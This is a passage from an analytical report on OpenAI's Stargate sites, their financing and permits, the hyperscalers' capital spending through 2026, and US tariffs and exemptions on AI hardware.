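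Altman told Trump, "we wouldn't be able to do this without you, Mr. President" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest $500B in US AI infrastructure*, 2025). That can't be literally true of Abilene, where construction had already begun. It could be true of later sites, but Altman didn't say there what OpenAI needed from the president.

OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to use other suppliers, because Microsoft had been the exclusive supplier of its new computing capacity. On the day of the White House announcement, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would instead have a right of first refusal, which means that OpenAI must offer it new business first but can go elsewhere if Microsoft declines. Microsoft had also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. GeekWire reported that the change cleared the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle and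 others on Stargate. A change to a private contract therefore explains how a project with several suppliers became possible in January 2025 without any federal measure. The election may still have made the partners more willing to sign.

The federal turn probably affected the date of the announcement. According to S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025), OpenAI chose the administration's second day to benefit from the political publicity. This is an analyst's interpretation rather than a company record, but it is consistent with construction having begun several months earlier.

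Elon Musk, a Trump adviser who owned the competing AI developer xAI, objected on X that the partners "don't actually have the money". Altman denied it. Musk had a commercial reason to disparage the project, but there was also a precedent for doubt. In 2017 Trump and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced a $10 billion factory in Wisconsin with 13,000 jobs. By 2021 Foxconn had reduced the plan to $672 million and 1,500 jobs, according to SiliconANGLE.

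### The slow start and the search for financing

Stargate has gone much further than the Foxconn factory, but it didn't start at the speed the partners had promised. Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank, DigitalBridge, and Stargate* gives the sequence:

- On 22 July 2025, six months after the White House event, OpenAI and Oracle announced an agreement to develop another 4.5 GW in the United States.
- On 23 September OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five new sites, bringing planned capacity to nearly 7 GW.
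- On 30 October OpenAI added a site in Michigan, for a total of more than 8 GW and a projected investment of more than $450 billion.

The partners promised to deploy $100 billion immediately. They almost certainly hadn't spent that much on US sites by the middle of 2025, though they may have committed it in contracts. The October figures work out to about $56 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the whole 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, the only Stargate site under construction until the third quarter of 2025, would cost about $67 billion, including chips.

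The same calculation shows why dollar totals are a poor way to compare Stargate with earlier plans. OpenAI's 2024 document implied a cost of $20 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, $500 billion would pay for 25 GW, but at $56 billion per gigawatt it pays for about 9 GW, though the two estimates may not cover the same equipment. A fivefold increase in dollars over the $100 billion plan could therefore mean a much smaller increase in capacity.

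The change from the 2024 plan is more modest when measured in gigawatts and completion dates. Data Center Dynamics described the original Microsoft project as a 5 GW data center, and Reuters gave its launch date as 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), an April 2026 survey of the sites, projects that five of the seven will be finished in the last quarter of 2028, with 8.1 GW between them. The plan grew by more than half, but the date of the main expansion hardly changed. This comparison can't show why the plan grew, and demand for AI rose a great deal in those two years.

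Raising the money proved difficult because lenders assessed each campus separately. In late 2025, according to Data Center Frontier, talks with an important backer of Oracle's roughly $10 billion Michigan project reportedly stalled. The investment firm Blue Owl, which had financed other Oracle data centers, reportedly pulled back from at least one major project. Presidential support had not removed the risk that OpenAI, which had enormous commitments and uncertain revenue, would be unable to pay its rent. In December SoftBank announced that it was acquiring DigitalBridge, which had about $108 billion of digital infrastructure assets. The purchase could make later Stargate projects easier to finance, but it only changes the ownership of existing data centers and does not itself add new ones.

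Ellison had predicted twenty buildings at Abilene, but Epoch AI counted eight in the project in April 2026. OpenAI had just dropped an expansion that would have taken the site from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, and chose to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then made an agreement with Crusoe for the adjacent 900 MW.

The cancellation therefore took 0.9 GW off Stargate's plans without reducing planned construction in Abilene. Conversely, a new OpenAI site may take turbines, builders or grid connections that another company would have used. Some of Stargate's new capacity therefore probably doesn't add to the national total, and a list of Stargate projects can't show how much.

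### Which government decisions the sites needed

The table combines Epoch AI's survey with the approvals and obstacles reported by Cleanview, Data Center Frontier and *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026).

| Site | Planned GW | Construction began | Power | Known approvals and obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Q2 2024 | On-site gas and grid | State permit for gas plant, August 2024 |
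| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Q3 2025 | On-site gas | State permit for full gas plant, November 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Q4 2025 | On-site gas | State block on gas pipeline; federal review |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Q3 2025 | On-site, type unknown | None identified |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Q1 2026 | Grid | None identified |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Q4 2025 | Grid | State approval of power supply; local opposition |
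| Lordstown, Ohio | up to 0.3 | Q4 2025 | Grid | Local ban on future data centers |
| Total | about 9.6 | | | |

Abilene accounts for 1.2 of the 9.6 GW, or one eighth. The critics are right that this eighth was already under way before the White House announcement, but that doesn't establish anything about the other 8.4 GW. However, Abilene also accounted for all of the 0.6 GW that Epoch AI found operating in April 2026, fifteen months after the announcement.

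None of these accounts identifies a 2025 federal measure that any of the six later sites needed before it could go ahead. The best-documented approval, for the Shackelford County site, came from the state of Texas. The state's first permit allowed gas engines with 709 megawatts of capacity, less than half of what the campus needs. Texas then paused approvals of data-center gas plants for two months, and in November 2026 it issued a replacement permit for 620 engines and 2,582 megawatts. By then, the builders had been at work for more than a year.

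New Mexico is the main exception, because the site's gas supply involves the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate pipelines. The state's land office blocked a pipeline to the site in March 2026. Cleanview reported that environmental groups were also asking FERC to slow its permitting to allow more public comment, which could delay the project by years. A quick federal approval could affect when the site's 2.2 GW begins operating. But the pipeline would have needed FERC approval under any president, so the policy turn matters here only if it makes the decision faster or more favorable. Epoch AI's September 2026 update still projected that the capacity would begin operating at the end of 2028.

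In Wisconsin, federal energy policy may even have been unhelpful. The project's developers plan to draw 70% of the power from solar, wind and batteries, while Trump's first energy orders were meant to boost fossil fuels and slow renewable development, according to Bisnow. In Michigan, state regulators approved the electricity supply in a way that caused a public backlash over transparency.

A search for site-specific approvals misses federal measures such as tax deductions and tariff exemptions, which lower the cost of servers at every site. OpenAI and Oracle announced their 4.5 GW agreement 18 days after Trump signed the tax law, and Oracle is to own the hardware at five of the seven sites. The law could have influenced the agreement. A deal of that size would normally take longer than 18 days to negotiate, but the parties could have anticipated the law.

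Son attributed SoftBank's investment to the election. SoftBank is to own the hardware in Milam County and Lordstown, which together have at most 1.5 GW, or 16% of the planned capacity. If Son's claim is true, the election could account directly for roughly that share. The indirect effect could be larger because SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI, whose payments support all seven sites. If Son would have invested anyway, the effect could be zero.

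### A campus in Indiana without a White House launch

Amazon began building a data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time as Crusoe started in Abilene. It had no White House launch and took its power from the grid. Cleanview's figures show that it grew faster:

| | Abilene (OpenAI) | New Carlisle (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| First capacity | Two buildings, about September 2025 | 500 megawatts, June 2025 |
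| Capacity in March 2026 | About one fifth of New Carlisle's | More than 1 GW |
| Main power strategy | On-site gas plant | Grid |

Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene is higher than Cleanview's. Epoch AI counted four buildings, totaling 0.6 GW, operating in April 2026, whereas Cleanview cited a June press release from Crusoe as evidence that the third and fourth buildings were not yet online. Indiana was well ahead of Abilene by either estimate.

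Construction in Abilene went quickly at first, then fell behind schedule. Crusoe finished the first two buildings in 12 months, faster than any other project that Cleanview has measured. It began the next two in March 2025, after the White House event, and missed its own target of March 2026. During the first winter, failures of power and cooling equipment reportedly took the site offline for days at a time. Building a private power plant also raised the cost. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants, while a building without chips typically costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt.

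This comparison shows that a company could build at this scale and speed without the president's sponsorship. It is much weaker evidence about federal policy as a whole, because both campuses were under the same tax law, tariffs and national permitting rules from January 2025. Amazon also had long experience of building data centers and could pay for them from its own revenue, whereas Crusoe had never built a large one. Two sites are too few to separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of choosing grid power.

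### The Ohio lease and the position in late 2026

OpenAI introduced Stargate in January 2025 as a new company with $500 billion to invest. By April 2026, in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI was describing it as its own "long-term effort" to build computing capacity. The goal was now to secure 10 GW by 2029, which OpenAI said it had already passed. But capacity counts as secured long before anyone can use it. In September 2026, Uko's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* reported that both companies were looking for sites of just 20–30 megawatts because the gigawatt projects were behind schedule.

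The largest addition came on 17 August 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease for about 8 GW at a campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build and own the campus. The 8 GW covers only the computers, not cooling, so it isn't strictly comparable with Epoch AI's figures for whole facilities. Added to the seven earlier sites, it brings the total to at least 17.6 GW and reduces Abilene's share to less than 7%. It also puts more than half of the capacity at sites tied to SoftBank, which makes Son's reasons for investing more important than they were for the first seven sites.

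Federal involvement is much more visible here than at the other sites. The Energy Department controls part of the land. In February 2026 Trump unveiled the 9.2 GW gas plant planned for the area, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *OpenAI in Talks to Lease OH Data Center* (2026). In June federal officials accepted the campus into FAST-41, a program that coordinates agencies' reviews on a published timetable. OpenAI thanked the administration for helping to redevelop the site.

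Even so, the first phase may not depend on federal land. SB Energy's permit applications covered a little over 1,000 acres of private property near the old plant (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). The first 800 megawatts, due in 2028, will mostly use the existing grid. Later phases need new power plants and transmission lines, and Ohio's siting board has to approve both. FAST-41 doesn't waive any environmental law, and in July Ohio's environmental agency reportedly asked for more information before it would continue a water-quality review. The federal contribution could still be large if it opens land for the later phases or shortens the reviews, but it can't be measured yet because construction is planned through 2032 and no capacity is finished.

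In 2025, lenders faced the risk that OpenAI couldn't pay. In Ohio, a private guarantee from Nvidia addresses that risk for the first 4.25 GW of the PORTS-Pike campus, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. If OpenAI stops paying rent or becomes insolvent, SB Energy can find another tenant or sell the property. Nvidia then pays the difference between the amount recovered and a guaranteed minimum, up to a total of $105 billion, and OpenAI has to reimburse it. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. It has an obvious interest in the project because the campus will use only its AI computing equipment. The guarantee is direct evidence that the financing required protection against an OpenAI default, and no federal agency provided that protection.

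Oracle was still raising money for its part of Stargate in November 2026. Its contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years (Scott, 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*). ServerNews reported in *Oracle исчерпала многомиллиардный лимит на привлечение заёмных средств* (2026) that Oracle planned to raise $10 billion from bonds and $10 billion from new shares. On 20 November, 22 months after Musk's objection, Oracle declared the OpenAI contract fully funded. Musk was probably right that the partners didn't have $500 billion at the start, but wrong if he was implying that they couldn't raise large sums later.

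In the same statement, Oracle called Abilene "nearly complete", although Epoch AI had projected completion by the end of September. Oracle also described Shackelford County as "fully permitted", one day after Texas issued the permit for the full gas plant.

State and local governments could still slow the remaining sites. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November after campaigning for curbs on data center construction, and voters approved dozens of measures to limit AI infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised during the campaign to pause all data center permits until new safeguards were in place. In Ohio, Pike County (2026) published proposed terms for the campus on 18 November, offering SB Energy a 15-year property tax exemption on each building in return for payments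 of up to $1.5 billion. The county was still asking residents for comments before signing.

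## Why the largest technology companies raised their spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta could pay for most of their building from their own revenue, while Stargate's partners depended on lenders and outside investors for much of their money. Every quarter, executives at the four companies told shareholders how much they planned to spend and why. In early 2025 their plans totaled only about 5% more than Morgan Stanley had forecast before the election. By October 2026 they expected to spend $720–740 billion in a single year. Executives attributed the increases to customer demand, competition in AI and component prices. They didn't cite federal policy as a reason to spend more, although two of the companies praised Trump in other contexts.

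### Plans announced around the inauguration

Microsoft was the first of these companies to announce its spending, on 3 January 2025. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025) that Microsoft was "on track" to invest about $80 billion in AI data centers, more than half of it in the United States. The figure is for Microsoft's fiscal year, which runs from July to June, so half of that year was already over. It also matched the company's existing rate of spending, about $20 billion a quarter, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft to Spend $80 Billion on AI Datacenters in FY 2025*.

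Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a budget of $60–65 billion on 24 January, three days after the Stargate event. Alphabet followed on 4 February with about $75 billion. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts to expect around $100 billion or more, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The four plans total $317.5 billion (80 + 62.5 + 75 + 100), using the midpoint of Meta's range. That is 5.4% above Morgan Stanley's $301.2 billion. The total is somewhat too low because Microsoft's figure covers a fiscal year and the others cover calendar years. On its earnings call of 29 January, Microsoft (2025) reported capex of $22.6 billion for the December quarter and said it expected similar amounts in the next two. Four quarters at that rate would be about $90 billion, which would raise the total to $328 billion, 9% above Morgan Stanley's figure.

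Alphabet and Meta accounted for nearly all of the early excess. Alphabet planned to spend $16 billion more than the analysts' consensus of $58.7 billion, and Meta planned to spend $9–14 billion more than a consensus of $50.7 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). In Alphabet's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Anat Ashkenazi reminded investors that the company had told them in October, before the election, to expect higher capital spending. Alphabet could still have settled on the exact amount after the election. Part of Meta's budget was for a data center in Louisiana that it had announced earlier.

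Nine days after the inauguration, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said capex would grow more slowly in the fiscal year starting in July 2025 than in the year before. If Microsoft's managers saw the new administration as a reason to build faster, that view had not yet changed their forecast.

### The increases up to October 2026

The table follows each company's guidance, using company statements, press reports and Fitzgerald's October 2026 tally. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same total.

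| Company | Date | Guidance | What executives cited at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | October 2024 | Higher in 2025, no figure | Expansion of AI work |
| | February 2025 | About $75bn for 2025 | Expansion of AI work; cloud demand above capacity |
| | October 2025 | $91–93bn, up from $85bn | Customer demand |
| | February 2026 | $175–185bn for 2026 | Customer demand |
| | July 2026 | $195–205bn | Strong demand for AI in the cloud |
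| Amazon | February 2025 | About $100bn or more for 2025 | AI infrastructure |
| | October 2025 | About $125bn | Demand for cloud capacity |
| | February 2026 | About $200bn for 2026 | Demand; AI, chips, robotics and satellites |
| | July 2026 | About $220bn | Higher memory prices |
| Meta | January 2025 | $60–65bn for 2025 | Generative AI and the existing business |
| | April 2025 | $64–72bn | Pace of progress in AI |
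| | January 2026 | $115–135bn for 2026 | Expected "major AI acceleration" |
| | October 2026 | $135–145bn, after $130–145bn in July | Heavy computing needs of its Muse AI |
| Microsoft | January 2025 | About $80bn for fiscal 2025 | AI training and cloud applications |
| | January 2026 | At least $140bn for 2026 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | Demand above capacity |
| | October 2026 | About $170bn, down from $175bn in July | Late deliveries of outside capacity |
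| All four | October 2026 | $720–740bn for 2026 | |

Two of these entries explain the higher budgets only indirectly. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cited AI demand in July 2026 to explain an 82% rise in cloud revenue, and Meta's remark about Muse was about running costs.

The largest increases came when the companies set their budgets for 2026, with Alphabet's guidance roughly doubling. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Pichai said the money was "to meet customer demand" and take advantage of new opportunities. Amazon's $200 billion budget was 25% more than the $160 billion Wall Street expected, and Jassy had to assure analysts that it wasn't a "quixotic top-line grab", according to CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings*. These decisions came after the tax law and the permitting order of July 2025, so the dates alone can't rule out a policy effect.

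Some of the later increase in spending went to higher prices rather than more machines. Amazon raised its planned spending from $200 billion to $220 billion and attributed the increase to memory costs (Fortune, 2026). That $20 billion is between a fifth and a quarter of what the four companies added to their plans between January and July 2026. Meta's April 2025 increase also included higher hardware costs linked to tariffs.

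The October guidance may also prove too high. The companies had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, so meeting it would take another $205–225 billion in the last quarter. That is roughly what they spent in the third, but Meta would have to spend $49–59 billion after a record quarter of $35 billion. Microsoft has already fallen short of its own forecast, with capex of $45.2 billion in the September quarter instead of more than $50 billion, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*. If late deliveries caused the shortfall, the spending will move into 2027 without reducing the total.

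### Orders, capacity and the risk of building too little

Ashkenazi has said that Alphabet sets its budget by adding up demand from its own products and from cloud customers, working out how much computing that requires, and then pricing the equipment. A tax deduction or a tariff would mainly affect the last step. If servers became cheaper, managers might choose to serve more of the demand, or Alphabet might just spend less.

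Demand exceeded capacity before the policy turn. Ashkenazi said that Google Cloud ended 2024 with more demand than it could supply, and Hood said Microsoft was short of power and space. A cloud company that can't fill its orders may lose customers who need computing power now to its competitors.

Microsoft lost business this way when OpenAI turned to Oracle. By September 2025, Oracle's backlog, the contracted revenue it had yet to earn, had more than tripled to $455 billion, according to S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025). OpenAI alone had committed to paying Oracle $60 billion a year.

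Microsoft underestimated demand a second time. In January 2025, Hood expected capacity to roughly match near-term demand by the end of June 2025. In January 2026, she told investors that the shortage would last until at least June 2026. Growth at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, slipped from 40% to 39%, which the investor Tunguz attributed to a lack of capacity.

Executives consider surplus capacity less dangerous than a shortage because they can find other uses for it. Hood called Microsoft's infrastructure "fungible", meaning the same buildings can serve AI training, AI products or ordinary cloud customers. Ashkenazi said Alphabet could move capacity between search, cloud and research. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said servers bought for generative AI could also run the systems behind its feeds and advertising. A customer lost to a shortage may sign a multi-year contract with a competitor.

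This reasoning is sound for one company with slightly too much capacity. It is weaker if all of them overbuild, because each would be looking for other uses for its spare capacity at the same time. Servers also age quickly. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, and servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026.

The order books give the executives' explanation support that doesn't depend on their word. Microsoft's backlog rose from $298 billion at the end of 2024 to $392 billion in September 2025. The later increases at its competitors were much larger:

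| Backlog ($bn) | September 2025 | June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 200 | 496 | 296 |
| Google Cloud | 155 | 514 | 359 |

The figures for June 2026 come from Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* and FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*. In nine months the two companies added $655 billion of orders, more than the roughly $420 billion they plan to spend in 2026. This comparison makes the spending look easier to recover than it is, because the orders will bring in revenue over several years and revenue isn't profit. But the orders make it hard to argue that the demand existed only in speeches. Jassy said in July that Amazon would be short of capacity in 2026 and probably in 2027, and called the demand already in place for 2028 "striking", according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*.

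A few AI developers account for much of this backlog, so its value depends on those customers. Tunguz put Microsoft's contracted business with a single customer at $281 billion in January 2026. CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings* reported that Hood and chief executive Satya Nadella had to address concerns on the same earnings call about how much of the backlog depended on OpenAI. Some of the money also comes back to the companies that invested it. Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic, which buys computing power from both.

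Meta fits this account less well because it had no large cloud business with orders to fill. It competes for users and to have the best models. Its 2026 budget rose as it tried to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026). A year earlier, Li had said that most of the 2025 budget would go to the existing business, but cautioned that the same equipment can serve both purposes.

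Competition could also spread the effect of a federal measure. If a faster permit lets one company open a campus a year early, its competitors may build more in response, and their executives would truthfully cite competition as the reason. This makes it risky to treat policy and competition as entirely separate causes. Still, the shortages and the contest for customers began before January 2025.

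### DeepSeek and the growth of AI revenue

The release of DeepSeek's R1 gave the companies a reason to cut their budgets within days of announcing them. If good models needed much less computing power, the planned data centers might be too large. Analysts asked Microsoft and Meta about this on 29 January and Alphabet on 4 February.

Nadella replied that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it, as had happened when computing moved to the cloud. Pichai made much the same argument. Zuckerberg was less certain, and said on the call reproduced in *Zuckerberg says he’s focused on growing Facebook’s ‘cultural influence’* (Steiner, 2025) that it was too early to judge the effect on capex. But newer models could give better answers by using more computing power for each question, and Meta had billions of people to serve. He expected heavy investment to be "a strategic advantage over time",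 but allowed that Meta might "learn otherwise".

Meta kept the budget it had announced five days earlier. Alphabet and Amazon announced theirs eight and ten days after Nvidia's record loss of market value, and Alphabet's was well above what analysts expected. Ten days is too little time to replan a year's construction, so the increases later in 2025 are stronger evidence that DeepSeek didn't change the companies' plans. The executives also weren't simply giving shareholders what they wanted, since Microsoft's shares fell 4.2% the morning after its call as investors worried about AI spending (Bakst, 2025, *Microsoft’s AI grew 157% year over year*).

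Sales growth helped the executives justify their plans. In January 2025 Microsoft's AI business was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $13 billion, up 175% in a year. In September Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) estimated that generative AI was adding about $50 billion a quarter to the revenue of 20 large cloud and internet companies. Their capex that spring was $127 billion a quarter, so the extra revenue equaled about 40% of it, before running costs. The gap means that the companies were building for revenue they expected later. It doesn't prove the investment unprofitable, because servers and buildings earn money for years.

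Much of that revenue has since arrived. Google Cloud's sales rose from $12 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $31 billion in the third quarter of 2026, double the figure a year earlier, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Azure's sales reached $33.2 billion in the same quarter, up 48%. Growth at Amazon Web Services rose from 20% in the third quarter of 2025 to 37% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures include ordinary cloud services as well as AI, but Amazon said its AI business alone was bringing in more than $25 billion a year by mid-2026.

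### Whether executives credited federal policy

Meta's call of 29 January 2025 comes closest to linking the policy turn with a company's plans. While discussing relations with governments, Zuckerberg told investors that the country now had an administration that was "proud of our leading companies" and wanted American technology to win. He expected this to help innovation. When Li later presented the capex budget, she attributed it to generative AI and the existing business. She also listed US and European regulation as threats to Meta's results.

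Zuckerberg used political language when he announced the budget five days earlier, writing in a post that the investment would "extend American technology leadership" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Says Meta to Spend Up to $65B on AI*). In that phrase he described a benefit to the country but did not cite any federal measure as a reason for the spending.

Smith aimed his post for Microsoft more openly at the incoming administration. He praised Trump's 2019 executive order on AI and asked for more research funding, practical export controls and no "heavy-handed regulations", but he didn't make the $80 billion conditional on any of this. Federal policy came up as a complication on the company's call that month, when Hood said uncertainty over tariffs had influenced Windows sales.

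Both companies had reasons to flatter Trump. Data Center Dynamics reported that Meta agreed, in the week of its call, to pay him $25 million to settle a lawsuit over his suspended accounts. That month Zuckerberg also put a Trump ally on Meta's board, ended fact-checking in the United States, visited Mar-a-Lago and co-hosted a reception for the inauguration, according to Fortune (2025). He would presumably also have credited Trump with Meta's $65 billion budget if that were plausible. He did not, which is some evidence against policy having had a large effect on Meta's first 2025 budget.

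Executives' explanations on earnings calls aren't conclusive, because executives have reasons to cite customer demand and keep quiet about policy even if policy also affected their spending. Investors want to hear that customers are waiting. A chief executive who said that a data center made sense only because of a tax deduction or a friendly regulator would be telling investors that the next Congress or president could make it unprofitable. Publicly thanking the government could also put off customers abroad and, at companies with antitrust cases before federal courts, look like a political bargain.

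Policy can also affect demand. If SoftBank invested in Stargate because of Trump's election, as Son said, some of OpenAI's orders for computing power could also have depended on the election. A cloud company filling those orders would see only a large customer with a signed contract. Earnings calls are good evidence of what managers reacted to, but not of everything that influenced their customers' orders.

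### Spending overtakes cash flow

For most of this period, the four companies could raise their budgets without outside funding, but that is changing. By Fitzgerald's count, their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

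Alphabet's capital spending that quarter was $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash from its operations. A European fine and inventory for sales of its own AI chips added to the shortfall. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The next day its shares fell nearly 13%, which *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (EconoTimes, 2026) linked to disappointing advertising revenue as well as the cost of AI.

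The companies are not planning cuts. Alphabet expects its capital expenditure to rise significantly in 2027, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more." Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." Alphabet also has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, which would make a sudden cut difficult. Meta is using outside money for part of its expansion. It will own 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings from the joint owners.

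Financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power, according to an August 2026 analysis of Anthropic's expansion listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The four hyperscalers are also profitable enough to borrow a great deal. But each further increase in spending now depends more on lenders and shareholders, who can refuse or demand better terms. This reliance also makes federal tax policy more relevant to the companies' budgets than it was in 2024, when Alphabet alone had $72.8 billion of free cash flow and could have bought more servers without help.

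## Tariffs on AI hardware and the exemptions from them

Tariffs were the part of federal policy most likely to make AI data centers more expensive, because companies import very large numbers of servers. Exemptions largely prevented that increase. From April 2025 to December 2026, most servers and AI chips for US data centers were exempt from the main new duties, but metals and much electrical equipment were not. In the worked example below, the duties in force add about 2% to the cost of a data center. A 25% duty on servers would raise that to about 18%.

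### The April 2025 tariffs and the first exemption

Trump based the first tariffs of his second term on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives presidents economic powers in emergencies that originate abroad. *The Supreme Court Update* (Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues, 2026) says he imposed them in response to drug trafficking, at initial rates of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods. The "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2025 added a 10% baseline for most countries and higher rates for some, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s sweeping ‘Liberation Day’ tariffs*.

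Servers and chips faced the reciprocal tariffs for less than a week. On 11 April the customs agency exempted 20 product categories and backdated the change to 5 April. The Express Tribune reported that the list included semiconductors, memory chips and tariff code 8471, which covers computers and data processing machines of all kinds. Officials gave no reason for the change. The exemption applied only to the reciprocal tariffs, so importers of servers made in China still owed the duty linked to drug trafficking.

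Steel, aluminum and copper got no such relief. They are subject to tariffs under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows import taxes on national-security grounds. Trump raised the steel and aluminum rate to 50% for most countries in June 2025 and imposed a 50% tariff on semi-finished copper products in August. Data centers use these metals in structural frames, cooling systems, cables and transformers.

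### The chip tariff of January 2026

On 22 December 2025 the Commerce Department completed a Section 232 investigation of semiconductors, according to EY (2026), and three weeks later Trump imposed a 25% duty on some advanced chips and the machines that contain them. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* shows how few products it covers. A chip has to fall into one of two narrow bands, defined by its processing performance and by how quickly it exchanges data with its memory:

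- performance between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- performance between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

Nvidia's H200, which reached customers in 2024, has a bandwidth of 4,800 and falls in the first band. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 8,000, falls in neither. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the duty as applying to chips not intended for use in the United States. The customs rules are consistent with that aim because they deny importers the usual refund of duty on goods they later re-export.

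Even chips inside the bands are exempt from the duty if they are for a "U.S. data center", which the rules define as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. The gigawatt campuses of Stargate and the hyperscalers qualify, but the 20–30 megawatt sites that OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking in September 2026 would not. Smaller sites can still avoid the duty by using chips outside the bands, or through separate exemptions for startups, research and repairs.

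Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and collected almost no chip duty on them. Hsiao attributes this to the data center exemption. That probably overstates the exemption's effect, since the duty would not have applied to the newest AI chips even without it. The exemption would matter much more if the government extended the tariff to all servers.

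### The Supreme Court ruling and the position in December 2026

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The decision invalidated both the reciprocal tariffs and those linked to drug trafficking (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The Section 232 duties on metals and chips survived because they have a different legal basis. Trump ordered officials to stop collecting the IEEPA tariffs "as soon as practicable", according to EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber. The same day, he replaced them with a 10% charge on imports worldwide under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Dorsey & Whitney expected importers to receive refunds of the invalidated duties, which would reduce the final cost of some equipment bought in 2025.

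Section 122 tariffs can last only 150 days, so this one expired on 24 July. Trump went ahead with replacements just as the deadline arrived, according to WTOP News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026). The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) imposed them on 60 economies under Section 301 of the Trade Act, on the grounds that these economies don't effectively ban imports made with forced labor. Section 301 duties have no fixed expiry date, as TrendForce notes.

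USTR may soon add to these tariffs. On 25 November it found that 14 economies' excess manufacturing capacity also justified tariffs and proposed maximum rates. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports that USTR took the existing Section 301 duties into account, so importers wouldn't simply add the two rates together. None of the proposed rates is in effect, and companies have until 5 January 2027 to comment.

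| Origin | General duty since 24 July 2026 | Maximum proposed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 10%; none on goods that enter duty-free under the North American trade agreement | No proposal yet |
| Taiwan | 10%, including the ordinary duty | 15% |
| European Union | 10%, including the ordinary duty | 15% |
| Japan, South Korea | 12.5%, including the ordinary duty | 15% |
| Malaysia | 10% | 18% |
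| Thailand | 12.5% | 18% |
| China | 12.5% | 20% |
| Vietnam | 12.5% | 35%, or 20% with a trade agreement |

Servers very probably remain exempt from the July duties. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 301 Forced Labor Import Duties* exempts "semiconductor articles", and in the January rules that term included data processing units and their parts. The law firm Steptoe says the administration largely carried over the exemptions from the earlier tariffs. The industry group CTA had asked USTR to keep every product code on the draft exemption list and add more consumer technology.

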